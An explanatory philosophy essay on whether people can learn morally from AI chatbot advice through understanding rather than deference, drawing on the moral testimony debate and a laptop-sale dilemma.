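# Using AI moral advice for moral growth without deferring to it

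## Moral growth and two ways of learning from advice

Moral advice is any recommendation, reason, question or perspective that reaches someone deciding what they ought to do. People have long gotten it from relatives, friends, clergy and books, and they now also get it from chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that learn from text to produce replies. Philosophers call an AI system built or used to help with moral decisions an artificial moral advisor. They disagree about whether such a system could make its users better moral reasoners or would only give them conclusions. Much of the disagreement goes back to an older debate about moral testimony, which is a person's statement on a moral question, taken as a reason to believe what they say.

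Suppose you have agreed to sell your laptop to your uncle for $200, but then find that you could get $300 for it online, and you ask a chatbot what to do. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, took this dilemma from a published set of everyday moral conflicts and put it to participants in an experiment. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, generate four sentences of advice for each side. The advice to sell to your uncle described trust and integrity as "values that transcend any monetary gain" and added that his gratitude would bring you more joy than the extra money could. The advice to sell online mentioned a fair market opportunity, listed things you might do with another $100, and said that your uncle would see the sale as "a smart financial move".

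Even if you read the case for the uncle, agree with it, and rightly let him have the laptop, you may not have become better at moral questions. That depends on what "better" means.

### What would count as growth

One answer concerns motives. In *Rage against the authority machines*, a paper on the design of artificial moral advisors, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) adopt better motivation as a minimal requirement for moral enhancement. They draw on two earlier definitions. For the philosopher Thomas Douglas, an enhancement is an intervention that we can expect to leave a person with morally better motives than before. For Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, it must strengthen the disposition to try to do what one thinks one morally ought to do. An intervention can meet the second definition without meeting the first. If the chatbot has convinced you that you ought to take the $300, a stronger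 disposition to follow your own moral judgement makes you more determined to break your promise. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai take from both definitions the idea that the change must happen inside the person. Someone who keeps a promise purely for fear of a family row has conformed to a norm, but their motives may not have changed.

By this standard, GPT-4o's case for the uncle is odd. It recommends giving up $100, then presents gratitude, fulfilment and admiration as rewards for doing so. A reader who keeps the promise to get those rewards has done the generous thing for personal gain.

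Another answer appeals to moral understanding, which means grasping why something is right or wrong well enough to explain it and to judge new cases. The philosopher Alison Hills, who has developed this idea in detail, treats moral understanding as a set of abilities in *Moral Testimony* (2013), a survey of the debate. On her account, it matters whether you can see that having given your word is a reason to sell to your uncle, and can use that reason in other cases.

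Skill is a third candidate. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai take it from Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, who holds that being a moral agent takes repeated practice in the right conditions and close attention to what matters morally in each situation. Part of this skill is noticing, so a skilled person would have seen that the promise mattered on first seeing the $300 price, before typing anything. Skill can also fade from disuse, which Vallor calls moral deskilling.

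A single reply from a chatbot can serve one of these and neglect another. If it asks you to picture your uncle arriving with the cash and hearing that the laptop has gone, you may well become readier to give up the $100, but you learn nothing about why a promise binds when nobody would be upset. It could instead explain clearly that giving your word lets the other person stop looking and plan around you, so a promise is meant to hold even if a better offer comes along. You might understand this well enough to explain it to a friend and still sell to the online buyer. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai list weakness of will among the ordinary failings, along with missing information and bias. And if the chatbot gives you explanations this clear whenever you ask, you may understand more of the cases you bring to it but get worse at working one out alone.

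This complicates Landes, Voinea and Uszkai's own argument. They hold that moral growth requires better motives, but much of their case for one way of taking advice over another rests on understanding and practice. Seeing a reason plausibly helps a person care about it, but that is a further claim, and an experiment that measures whether people see a reason doesn't measure whether they care about it. On any of the three accounts, growth also has to last, so a resolve that fades within days doesn't count.

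### Telling and showing

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai use an example to distinguish two ways of learning from other people. Sonja and Rahij are deciding whether to go for a walk when Rahij notices that it has started to rain. He can tell Sonja "it is raining", and she will believe him because she trusts him and thinks he is clear-headed. Or he can point at the window so that she turns and sees the rain herself. Either way, she gains the same knowledge and the same reason to stay in. But her belief rests on Rahij if he tells her, whereas if he points, he only directs her to the evidence and her belief rests on what she sees.

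Deference is believing something because an adviser said it, so that the belief rests at least partly on the adviser. Inspiration is learning that is prompted by an adviser's words but rests on the learner's own assessment. Both start with what the adviser said, and they differ mostly in what sustains the belief afterwards. People can learn more through deference, which is how most people know that Constantine XI was the last emperor of Byzantium, or why the sky is blue. Inspiration is limited by the learner's patience, knowledge and ability.

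In the laptop example, the chatbot's reply may contain the sentence "You should sell it to your uncle", and you may simply take its word. Or it may contain a reminder that you promised him, and you may think about that and find that it decides the matter. This differs from the rain example because anyone with working eyes can look out of the window and see whether it is raining, whereas you have to weigh a promise, and two careful people can weigh it differently. But the examples are alike in that what convinces you is something you could have come across without the adviser, perhaps in a note on the fridge.

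The grammar of the advice does not separate the two either. "Are you sure you want to let your uncle down?" is phrased as a question but can work as a verdict, and a flat assertion can prompt someone to think.

The contrast goes back to Grice's *Meaning* (1957), a paper about what it is for a speaker to mean something. Grice distinguished telling from "deliberately and openly letting someone know". In his main example, you show Mr X either a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X or a drawing you made of the same thing. The photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if he had found it in his room by accident, so it hardly matters whether he recognises what you intend by showing it. The drawing works only if he takes you to be informing him of something; otherwise he will see only a doodle. Grice concluded that to mean something is, roughly, to intend to produce a belief by getting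 the audience to recognise that intention.

A person can openly try to get someone to believe something without telling them so. When Herod presents Salome with the head of St John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants this. But the head would convince her even if she never thought about his intentions. Grice says the same of a child who feels faint and lets its mother see how pale it is.

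The rain scene is not in his paper, and it fits his scheme a little awkwardly because he counts pointing a man to the door as meaning something. Rahij's gesture also means something, "look over there", and Sonja relies on him for that, but she relies on her own eyes to see the rain. With most good advice, you probably trust the adviser enough to look where they point, and then see for yourself what is there.

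In *Moral testimony*, a later paper with the same main title as her survey, Hills (2019) carries the contrast over from meaning to knowledge. She distinguishes transmission, which gives the hearer second-hand knowledge, from propagation, which gives first-hand knowledge. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai treat their pair of terms as a purely stylistic choice. Hills bases her distinction on what the hearer's knowledge rests on, whereas Grice (1957) based his on the speaker's intentions. Her version is easier to apply to an LLM, at least for inspiration, because the user relies on their own assessment whether or not the model intends anything.

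### Three tests

Deference and inspiration can look identical from the outside. In either case, your uncle gets the laptop, and you tell anyone who asks that it was the right thing to do. Three questions help tell them apart. The first comes from what Landes, Voinea and Uszkai write about authority, and the other two come from Hills's account of understanding.

One way to tell whether you deferred to an adviser is to ask whether your belief would survive learning that the adviser is unreliable. If an authority turns out to be untrustworthy, or to have a fake degree, we gain a reason to doubt whatever we learned by deferring to it. In the laptop experiment, the same model argued for the uncle and for the online buyer, each time because it was instructed to. Once you know that, the mere fact that it sided with your uncle is no evidence about who should get the laptop. Your conviction has lost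 its support if it rested on the chatbot's verdict, but not if it rested on the promise, because you still made the promise.

The test is about what you would still have reason to believe. People do keep beliefs out of habit or pride after losing the grounds for them, and this stubbornness can be mistaken for inspiration. The result can also be mixed. If you were persuaded partly by the model's prediction that your uncle would be grateful, you lose that reason when you stop trusting the model, but the promise is still a reason.

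According to Hills, someone who understands why a moral claim *p* is true judges that *p* is true and that *q* is the reason. They also have six abilities that they can exercise in the right sort of circumstances, including the ability to explain in their own words why *p* is true. Let *p* be the claim that you ought to sell your uncle the laptop for $200, and *q* the fact that you promised it to him at that price. Let *p′* and *q′* be the matching claim and reason when you made the promise to a stranger.

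| Ability | In the laptop case |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why *p* | A friend says the promise settles it, and you see how |
| Explain why *p* in your own words | You tell your sister why you turned down $300 |
| Get from *q* to *p* | Reminded of the promise, you conclude that your uncle should have the laptop |
| Get from *q′* to *p′* | On hearing that you promised it to a stranger, you conclude that the stranger should have it |
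| Given *p*, find the right reason *q* | Knowing only that your uncle should have it, you pick out the promise and not his gratitude |
| Given *p′*, find the right reason *q′* | You do the same for the stranger |

A person who understands the reason might tell their sister, "He stopped looking for a laptop because I said he could have mine," a thought that does not appear in GPT-4o's text. If they instead say that integrity transcends monetary gain, they are repeating the model's phrase, and their sister could reasonably ask what it means.

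Sliwa (2017) doesn't accept that understanding requires this kind of articulacy. She argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list is too narrow, partly because it cannot account for the importance of first-personal experience. Someone who once went to collect a thing a friend had promised them and found it sold may know at once what to do about the uncle but have little to say about why. So a good explanation in their own words is decent evidence that a person understands, while a halting one is weak evidence that they don't.

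One way to test your understanding is to judge a changed case. If the buyer were a stranger instead of your uncle, a reason based on your promise would still apply, but one based on closeness to your uncle would not, and you might then think you could take the extra $100. GPT-4o's text started with the relationship and moved on to reliability without separating the two, so a reader who had merely accepted its conclusion would not know which reason applied to the stranger. Other changes test other parts of the reason. You might have told your uncle only that you would think about it, or he might plan to resell the laptop that afternoon for $300, or hear about the other offer and tell you to take it. Someone who understands can say how each change affects the reason, even if they remain unsure of the verdict. Requiring a particular verdict would be too strict, because people disagree about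 how much more they owe to family than to strangers.

Changed cases are harder to bluff through than explanations, because a recited answer is of little use in them. They also relate to the first benefit that Hills claims for understanding, that it lets a person make true judgements in other circumstances. The test works only if the person answers without the chatbot, since they could ask it about the changed case too.

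None of this shows that the belief is correct. Hills holds that understanding is factive, meaning that nobody can understand why *p* unless *p* is true. A user who reads the case for the online buyer, thinks it over and decides that family deals are always provisional may keep that view after the adviser is discredited, explain it well, and apply it to both strangers and cousins. That user has thought independently but is wrong if promises bind in the ordinary way.

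### When the two ways mix

A chatbot tends to give its verdict and its reasons together, and people take something from each. Landes, Francis and Everett describe a friend who tells you not to buy a bike you want. The opinion alone might not persuade you, since your friend may know little about your taste in bikes. Then the friend reminds you that you want it for riding five flat, paved miles to work, and that this is a full-suspension downhill mountain bike. Now you can see for yourself why it is a poor choice. But if you also trust the friend's opinion, you may change your mind partly because of the reasons and partly because of who gave them. This is partial deference, in which the friend's opinion is one of several grounds for your new view.

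Philosophers disagree about what counts as deference. Some reserve the word for cases where testimony completely overrides competing reasons. Landes, Francis and Everett use it more widely, to include giving testimony considerable weight as evidence. The wider usage suits chatbots better, since few people set aside all their own reasons when they ask one a question. It also makes deference a matter of degree, which can be roughly measured by asking how far you would move back towards your original view if you learned that the adviser was unreliable. Participants in the experiment marked what should be done on a slider that ran from −50 for the egoistic option to 50 for the altruistic one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you start at 10, move to 30 after reading the advice, and drop back to 22 on learning that the adviser is unreliable. Of the 20 points you moved, 8 rested on trust in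 the chatbot and 12 on reasons you still accept. This calculation assumes that you reverse exactly the part of the change that came from trusting the chatbot, which real people may not do.

It also matters whether you already had a view. Marcus Lee and co-authors distinguish between someone telling you that *p* when you have no view on it and someone telling you that *p* when you already believe the opposite on evidence that they can also see. If you have no view about the laptop, the chatbot's verdict gives you one. But if you had decided that the $300 was acceptable, and the chatbot's verdict, based on the facts you typed in, supports your uncle's view, deferring means discounting a judgement you had reached yourself. That sounds worse than deferring when you have no view, though there may be a stronger case for it here, since you stand to gain $100 from being right and the chatbot does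 not. Hills reports wide agreement that adults may sometimes trust moral testimony if they have good reason to think their own judgement too biased.

A chatbot may also just agree with you. Suppose you already meant to keep a promise, and its approval makes you more confident. If it gave you no new reason, your added confidence rests on its say-so, even though you reached the verdict yourself.

Relying on others for facts seems safer than relying on them for moral judgments. If you are wondering whether you may eat meat, Hills writes, nobody disputes that you can take a friend's word on whether animals suffer. Howell (2012) opens *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* with the same contrast. He sees nothing wrong with using Google Maps to find his way around New York, then imagines an app called Google Morals that answers any ethical question he types. In the laptop case,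 you can sensibly take the chatbot's word on what such machines sell for and what the website charges in fees, and decide for yourself what you owe your uncle. If the chatbot proves unreliable, you then have to recheck the prices, but not your view of promises.

The division is hard to maintain in practice. "Your uncle will likely understand" looks like a factual prediction, but accepting it means giving up much of the moral objection to selling elsewhere. You are also better placed to make that prediction, because you know him. The word "fair" in "fair market opportunity" adds a moral judgment to a description. GPT-4o's case for the online buyer also leaves out the promise, so you could confirm every factual claim in it and still miss the fact that matters most.

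Advice can also concern how to apply a value to a case, which is neither plainly a factual question nor plainly a choice of values. Hills discusses the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is sincerely committed to opposing sexism but poor at recognising it outside blatant cases. Jones thinks he should have accepted the word of the women around him that certain men were sexist, even when he could not see why. Peter already has the value but relies on others to apply it. Similarly, you might be sure that promises bind but ask the chatbot whether saying "sure, it's yours for two hundred" over a family lunch amounted to one. This seems to be a limited kind of moral deference, since you leave the skilled part of the judgement to someone else, even if your motives are excellent.

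The hardest mixture to detect is a reason that a person can repeat but has taken on trust. Hills uses the term "pure moral testimony" for a moral claim that comes without reasons, such as "it is wrong to eat animals". She notes that most of the literature concentrates on such claims, although testimony can also include reasons. Advice like GPT-4o's consists almost entirely of reasons, so it is easy to confuse receiving a reason with seeing its force. You can accept "because breaking your word damages trust" just as you accept the date of a battle. Hills would say that you then know why you should keep the promise but don't understand why, because you may be unable to apply the reason to a similar case. Howell denies that knowing why and understanding why are so distinct, because knowing why also takes abilities. Hills answers that it may take fewer of them, and that if it takes as many, we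 should doubt whether anyone can pass on knowledge of why just by telling. On either view, being able to repeat a reason is not enough to understand it.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use LLMs, describes real conversations, some of them 200 exchanges or longer, in which users asked an AI whether their choices about spending, dating, careers and other personal matters were okay. They answered its verdicts with "you're right" and "I'll do it", and frequently adopted its moral language and the commitments it prescribed as their own standards, without doing their own moral reasoning. Transcripts don't fully show what users were thinking, and a person can type "you're right" after a good deal of thought. Still, a user who has only picked up the AI's vocabulary could give a good answer when asked to explain their view. Asking about a changed case, such as whether a strict budget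 should still hold when a friend needs a loan, would show sooner whether they understand it.

*Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes testimony that works mainly through deference from testimony that works cooperatively, and argues that the cooperative kind can be a source of moral understanding. In the laptop case, you might cooperate by asking the chatbot why the promise should outweigh $100, raising the objection that your uncle can easily find another machine, and judging whether the answer holds up.

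Your reason for holding a belief can also change over time. Hills allows that trusting a reliable testifier could be a first step, before you fit the judgement together with the rest of your moral outlook. You might sell to your uncle only because the chatbot told you to. A month later, someone backs out of a deal with you after you have turned down two other offers because of it, and you see what your own promise was for. Your belief would have failed all three tests on the day of the sale, but the same belief would pass them now.

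## Why deferring on moral questions may hold a person back

Suppose that selling the laptop to your uncle was the right thing to do, and that you did it only because the chatbot told you to. You wronged nobody. Pessimists about moral testimony think that something still went wrong, or at least that it would have been better to reach that decision without the chatbot. Optimists think that taking someone's word on a moral question is much like taking it on any other question.

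Pessimists can't rest their case on unreliable advisers. Hills notes that if moral judgements are generally unreliable, yours are too, so a general doubt gives you no reason to prefer your own view to a friend's. Yet people still think "it is important that I think about this matter myself". Howell shows the same feeling in a case where the only adviser is the person's former self. A man with amnesia who discovers that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie should probably believe it again. But if he discovers that he used to believe abortion was wrong, it seems odd for him to adopt that belief because of the discovery, even though he has no reason to think his former self was lying.

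### Understanding the reasons

Hills made her case in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) with the example of Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat but has started to see that eating it raises moral issues. Rather than think further, Eleanor asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes this.

Hills can allow that Eleanor now knows this. Her argument concerns what Eleanor still lacks, and it has three premises:

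1. Moral understanding is valuable, because it lets people judge new cases correctly and act for the right reasons.
2. It consists of abilities, such as explaining a verdict, which people develop through practice and can't usually pick up from being told.
3. Someone who simply trusts a verdict does not exercise those abilities.

She concludes that people have good reason not to take moral claims on trust, even from experts. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) disputes this.

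The need for practice is a reason not to defer habitually. Someone who works through most moral questions won't lose their abilities by taking a friend's word on one. It's also unclear that Eleanor would gain by ignoring her friend, since she could believe the friend and keep thinking about the question. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a blog post on Hills's argument, accepts that testimony gives knowledge at best but denies that we would understand more by disregarding reliable testimony.

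Hills's point about moral worth does apply to each individual act. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest, and held that only the first one's action has moral worth. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him it was right. He may have good motives, but he did not choose the action for the reasons that make it right, so she denies that it has moral worth. The same would apply to your sale to your uncle. Hills wants a virtuous person to be "her own moral compass", which she contrasts with merely "having access to a moral compass" (both quoted in Altepeter's talk abstract, *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*). Even a perfectly reliable moral adviser on your phone would only give you access to a moral compass.

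Howell thinks the point about moral worth is a mistake. Suppose Sally and Bobby both learn from their priest that lying is wrong. Bobby then tells the truth because the priest said so, while Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong. Howell finds Sally's attitude more natural, and if she knows that lying is wrong, she can act on that knowledge like anyone else. But the accounts of moral worth that Hills draws on require Sally to respond to whatever makes lying wrong, such as the other person's reliance on her, and the verdict alone doesn't include that.

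Julia Markovits, whose view Hills discusses, argues that testimony can itself be a good reason. If a doctor tells you to take a medicine, you have a good reason to take it and can take it for that reason. Hills answers that this obscures a real difference, since the doctor responds to evidence about the medicine and you respond only to the doctor. That seems right, but it shows only that the doctor has something you lack, and most people would still give you some credit for listening.

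### Character and practical wisdom

Howell thinks the main trouble with deference is something other than a lack of the understanding Hills describes. He imagines Urkel, who has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions. Urkel asks Google whether causing pain unnecessarily is bad, gets the answer "Yes", and can then derive, explain and defend many further conclusions. He has about as much of Hills's kind of understanding as anyone, but something is still badly wrong with him. Howell finds much to admire in Ursula, who can't explain her actions well and struggles to follow sophisticated ethical arguments, but reliably does the right thing and feels appropriately about it.

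His own argument starts from the roughly Aristotelian premise that a virtue is a lasting disposition to act, feel and believe in certain ways, and that in a virtuous person these parts support one another. He adds that a belief that rests on someone else's word doesn't reliably bring the feelings, motives and intuitions with it. So a person can believe and do the generous thing on someone's word without becoming generous. If a knowledgeable friend tells you that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera, you may believe it and still have no wish to hear it. Similarly, you can learn from an adviser that the basic needs of strangers matter as much as your family's and feel nothing for the strangers, or give them money and resent doing so.

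On this account, deference can be a sign of an existing fault, since someone who has to ask whether suffering is bad probably lacks the usual reactions to it. Deference can also let a person act without drawing on their own character. Gary, another of Howell's examples, has moral intuitions but doesn't trust them, so he looks up every moral question and does what Google says. His actions show that he is conscientious, but they don't draw on his honesty or kindness, if he has any. Finally, deference can leave a person with beliefs that aren't connected to each other. Someone who has taken it on trust that early abortion is permissible won't necessarily know what to think about infanticide. They may also miss a conflict with their other beliefs, because they don't know which reasons support the new one. A person with many such beliefs will praise and blame unpredictably, which makes them hard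 to trust.

Landes and colleagues draw from Howell the charge that moral deference is insincere, though the word is theirs. On this view, someone who becomes a vegan solely because a philosopher friend says it is right looks virtuous from the outside, but the behaviour doesn't come from their virtues. Howell comes closest to the charge in his example of clothes. He sees nothing wrong with wearing the shirt his wife recommends, but thinks it would be strange to assert that plaid looks great on plaid if he can't see it. "Insincere" seems too strong for a vegan who openly says, "My friend convinced me, and I don't really feel it yet." It fits better when someone repeats an adviser's moral language as if it expressed their own conviction.

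Howell sees these problems as faults in the person who defers, not in the act of deferring, which he thinks is often what a person should do. The fault varies with what they defer about. Suppose your parents ask whether they were good parents, and you ask a priest whether you may lie to them. You already value honesty and want to honour your parents, and the priest only weighs the two for you. Howell calls this derivative deference and finds it somewhat troubling, more so if you don't know which of your values the priest is using. He is most troubled by foundational deference, in which you take from the priest a new value that doesn't follow from any you already held.

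Hills replies that other ways of forming moral beliefs have the same weakness. You might "just see" that helping the needy is right but not care much, or "just see" that stem cell research is acceptable without connecting this to your other beliefs. And people who are told they ought to help the needy sometimes do help. Howell claims only that people are less likely to integrate a moral belief with their concerns and other beliefs when they defer, so the disagreement is partly about how people respond to being told what is right, which neither philosopher tries to measure.

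Roger Crisp, in *Moral testimony pessimism*, defends a related argument about practical wisdom, the capacity to see what a situation calls for and act on it. Exercising this capacity is part of being a good moral agent, and someone who relies on another person's verdict isn't exercising it, so they lose something of value. If exercising it is valuable in itself, they lose some of that value each time they defer, however wise they already are. Landes and colleagues compare this to skipping leg day at the gym, though that comparison makes the worry sound like one about habits.

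Crisp was answering Hallvard Lillehammer in *Symposium II*, a pair of papers from 2014. Lillehammer sees no distinctive puzzle about moral testimony and thinks its legitimacy depends largely on contingent facts, including whom we can trust. He doubts that relying on it is always objectionable. Crisp replies that pessimists need only hold that relying on moral testimony is bad *pro tanto*, meaning that there is always a reason against it, which other considerations may outweigh. This makes pessimism much easier to defend but leaves open how much the loss matters. If it matters very little, a pessimist and an optimist could give you the same advice in nearly every case. Covaci's (2019) doctoral thesis on the debate moves the discussion from single acts to repeated deference, where the losses that Hills and Howell describe can add up.

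### A duty to other people

The arguments so far concern what deference does to the person who defers. Iskra Fileva sets such reasons aside in a 2023 paper that Landes and colleagues summarise. She holds that members of a community share an effort to be more moral and to govern themselves morally, so everyone has "a duty—and not simply a right" to use their own moral reasoning. People who let others do the thinking enjoy the results without contributing, like someone who rides a bus without paying. Fileva also argues that a community is more likely to reach the truth if all its members reason, because somebody has to notice when a priest, a parent or a philosopher is wrong.

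This argument applies mostly to habitual deference. Taking a friend's word about one laptop hardly makes you a free rider, and Fileva objects to deference in many cases but not all. Unlike Howell's argument, hers would apply even to someone whose character suffered no harm. It also gets stronger as more people consult the same adviser. If you ask your aunt and your neighbour asks his rabbi, the two advisers may at least make different mistakes, and you and your neighbour can argue about what they said.

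### The case for ordinary advice

Sliwa thinks philosophers have made moral testimony look stranger than it is by choosing strange examples. In one of her own examples, Tom and Sara are planning their wedding. Sara's family, which is less wealthy than Tom's, has offered to cover less than half of the cost, and the couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's family for more. In another, a journalist is about to leave for a dangerous area and isn't sure whether dodging her family's questions would amount to lying. In each case, they ask a friend whose judgement they trust, and nobody finds this disturbing. The friend is giving moral advice as well as facts about how people will react, since Tom and Sara might know that his parents would happily pay and still wonder whether it was fair to ask.

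One reason for Tom and Sara to ask their friend is that they are biased. They will have to pay whatever their parents don't, so it suits them to think the request is fair, and knowing they are biased doesn't tell them how far to correct for it. Their friend has no money at stake. The other reason is that their friend may be better at recognizing unfairness. Sliwa compares applying a moral concept to reading an X-ray, which takes experience of many cases. Someone who grew up with several siblings, for example, may have had more practice at spotting unfairness than an only child.

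Hills accepts moral advice but distinguishes it from testimony, because you treat advice as a guide to your own reflection. Sliwa doubts that this distinction separates the good cases from the bad ones. If you asked a friend because you didn't trust your own reasoning, reasoning about the answer brings back the same bias, and you may well talk yourself out of accepting it. With $100 at stake on the laptop, you could easily start looking for a way out while thinking over the verdict. People also use their judgement when they accept testimony about other things. If a normally reliable doctor recommended cyanide for your headache, you would not just take it.

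Sliwa explains the disturbing examples in other ways. A man who sees a drowning child and phones a friend to ask whether saving the child is worth ruining his suit is shockingly ignorant, but given his ignorance, phoning is a good idea. Eleanor's problem is that vegetarianism is controversial, so she can't assume that a generally reliable friend is reliable about it. Similarly, if experts disagreed about whether your Monet was genuine, you couldn't settle the question by picking one of them. And someone who always asks her mother what to do, then blames her mother when things go wrong, wants to avoid responsibility.

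These explanations cover a lot, but Gary is a harder case. He can look up questions that are neither basic nor controversial, and he sincerely wants to do right. Sliwa might compare him to Maria, who in one of her examples has so little confidence that she leaves every moral decision to her husband. Sliwa says Maria has given up as an agent. Gary, though, has reflected on his own fallibility and chosen a sensible policy. People seem to be troubled that he defers every time, whereas Tom and Sara ask about one wedding.

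Sliwa answers the worry about moral worth by arguing that asking for advice can itself be a worthy act. Someone who is unsure and consults a better judge is handling their uncertainty in the right way and for the right reason. Avoiding reliable advice to earn more moral credit would be worse. If a weak swimmer sees a child drowning and calls to a friend to jump in, it would be odd to worry about whether the weak swimmer deserves full credit.

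### Counting wrong acts

Enoch (2014), in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*, starts from what we owe to the people our actions affect. He argues that, other things being equal, we have a duty to minimise the risk of acting wrongly. Deferring to a moral expert sometimes minimises that risk, so it is sometimes admirable and sometimes morally required.

Suppose, with invented figures, that you judge correctly 7 times in 10 and your adviser 9 times in 10. Over 100 decisions, you would act wrongly 30 times by following your own judgement and 10 times by following the adviser's. Deferring cuts your rate of wrong acts from 30% to 10%. If each decision has two options and your mistakes are independent of the adviser's, the 100 decisions divide up like this:

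| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| You right | 63 | 7 |
| You wrong | 27 | 3 |

Deferring changes nothing in the 66 cases where you and the AI agree. In the other 34, it corrects 27 of your mistakes and makes you abandon 7 correct judgements, a net gain of 20. If you don't defer, your character development probably won't be much consolation to the people wronged by those 20 additional mistakes.

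The most important assumption in this calculation is that you can tell who is reliable. If half of the available advisers are right 9 times in 10, the other half are right only 5 times in 10, and you choose between them at random, you will be right 7 times in 10 on average, the same as when you decided alone. You gain only by choosing better than chance. If you find a good adviser 3 times out of 4, you will be right 8 times in 10.

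The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that choosing a good adviser is especially hard in ethics. You can check a weather forecaster against the weather, but to check a moral adviser's answers you have to rely on your own moral reasoning. Sliwa replies that you also have no independent check on yourself, so this can't be a reason to prefer your own judgement. We can't check other people's eyesight without using our own senses either, and we still believe what they say they saw. She thinks you only need reason to believe that someone is reliable on the question. You may have seen them judge well before, know that they have thought about the issue, or have a recommendation from someone you trust. Howell adds that you can test a person on matters you understand and then defer to them on matters you don't.

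These replies work well for a friend of twenty years, but less well for an adviser you know only from its answers, because a good record on easy questions may not carry over to hard ones. An adviser who is right 9 times in 10 overall could be right every time about returning lost wallets and only half the time about when to put a parent in a care home. People who need help most may also be the worst at finding it, though Sliwa compares them to someone with severe colour blindness, who can safely ask almost anybody what colour a shirt is. That comparison is reassuring about the man with the suit, but less so about a person of average judgement looking for someone slightly better.

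Enoch's condition that other things be equal also matters. If the adviser's 10 mistakes are on average more than three times as serious as your 30, deferring does more harm than relying on your own judgment. The adviser also has to be right 90% of the time on the questions as you put them, even when you leave things out.

The comparison also changes if you don't always have time to consult the adviser. Suppose you can consult it on only 40 of the 100 decisions, because the other 60 come up in the middle of a conversation or a meeting. If you defer whenever you can, you act wrongly 4 times with advice and 18 times without it, for a total of 22. If working through all 100 yourself eventually made you right 8 times in 10, you would act wrongly only 20 times. That is slightly better than deferring, but you would do that well only after you had improved, and other people would suffer from the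 mistakes you made while learning.

The same figures give some support to Fileva's claim about communities. If eleven people are each right 7 times in 10 and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 92% of the time. If all eleven defer to the adviser, they will be right 90% of the time, and nobody will be in a position to notice the adviser's mistakes. Real neighbours share many prejudices, so 92% is optimistic.

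Enoch accepts that moral deference seems fishy even when it is justified, and he connects this feeling to the emotions that go with moral judgements. These emotions concern particular good or bad things, such as your uncle's disappointment, rather than rightness as such. A person who defers may care a great deal about doing whatever is right but feel nothing about the uncle's disappointment. Enoch also thinks the unease extends to opaque evidence in general, which indicates that an act is wrong without showing why. This fits one of Howell's examples, in which a future brain scanner could reveal what a wise person believed. Adopting that belief would still seem problematic, even though the scan rules out lying and manipulation.

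### Deferring first and understanding later

Children learn that they must share their toys or not hit other children long before they can say why, and Howell says they couldn't become moral agents without deferring in this way. But he suspects that deference matters less here than it seems to, because parents do much more than state rules. They encourage some behaviour and discourage other behaviour, hoping the child will acquire the right drives and feelings. A parent who says that hitting is wrong may also take the child to see the friend who is crying. An adviser who gives an adult only the rule leaves out most of what a parent provides.

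Adult novices, such as the trainee learning to read X-rays, are a closer comparison. The trainee has to learn which white blotches are signs of disease and which are artefacts, and Sliwa points out that it helps to ask an experienced supervisor about the doubtful ones. She thinks moral learning can work the same way. Someone who often can't tell whether an email is rude, and relies on a friend who can, may gradually get better at telling. Asking helps the trainee learn because they also look at the film themselves, and can look again after the supervisor answers. A trainee who passed on every film without looking at it would get equally accurate diagnoses but learn nothing about reading X-rays.

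Sliwa also thinks a person can learn from a friend both that a remark was wrong and that it was wrong because it was cruel. Physics students likewise begin by trusting textbooks and lectures, which may not be enough for understanding but are hard to do without. Howell agrees that weak moral knowledge can become stronger when a person learns why it is true, even if they also learn the reason by deferring. Hills also allows trust as a first step, but adds that integration with the person's other beliefs and feelings "would have to come later".

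So one can hold both that deference limits people and that growth often begins with it. Howell doubts that a belief you took from someone else still rests on their say-so once your own feelings, motives and reasons support it. The harm comes from beliefs that never gain this support. The philosophical argument doesn't guarantee that a belief will gain it, and an adult who can always ask again has less need to find out why the first answer was right than a child who must manage at school without a parent.

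### Where deference is acceptable to both sides

The two camps agree more about particular cases than their names suggest. Hills compares moral judgement to temperance. A temperate person would stop after one glass of wine. Some people who aren't yet temperate should try to do the same, because they will succeed and come closer to the virtue, but others will fail. Likewise, some people should practise judging for themselves, while others would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. Howell thinks that anyone should defer in an emergency when doing nothing would have dire consequences, and that a sociopath should often defer in ordinary life. Sliwa, an optimist, rules out settling controversial questions by testimony. She says that someone who became a consequentialist on another person's word would not have a justified belief.

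Suppose your uncle is at the door with his $200 and the online buyer wants an answer in ten minutes. You know you should keep your promises, but you can't decide whether what you said over lunch was one, and you suspect the extra $100 is influencing you. Your sister has nothing to gain and has judged similar family situations well before. She says it was a promise, and you believe her. Sliwa and Enoch would approve. Howell could call this derivative deference, since your sister is applying a value you already hold. Hills could accept it from someone who knows their own judgement is biased, though she would want you to work out afterwards what your sister had seen. They would all be more uneasy if you had asked her whether promises matter.

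## Whether an adviser must understand what it says

Your sister knows what a promise is because she has made promises and relied on other people's. If she judged the laptop question carelessly, she will also have to face your uncle at the next family lunch. A chatbot that gives you the same answer has no such history and won't have to face anyone. Some critics think this spoils its moral advice, either because an LLM produces text without any concern for truth or because moral advice has to come from someone who can answer for it.

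### Text without concern for truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made "bullshit" a technical term for speech that is indifferent to truth. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, but a student bluffing about a book they never opened doesn't care what is true, as long as the bluff works. Several philosophers say that LLMs bullshit in this sense. An LLM learns by predicting the next word across enormous amounts of text, which they argue makes it a device for producing plausible sentences, whether true or false. On their view, it can't care about truth because it can't care about anything, yet it produces sentences that look like answers. They therefore don't have to show that it intends to deceive anyone.

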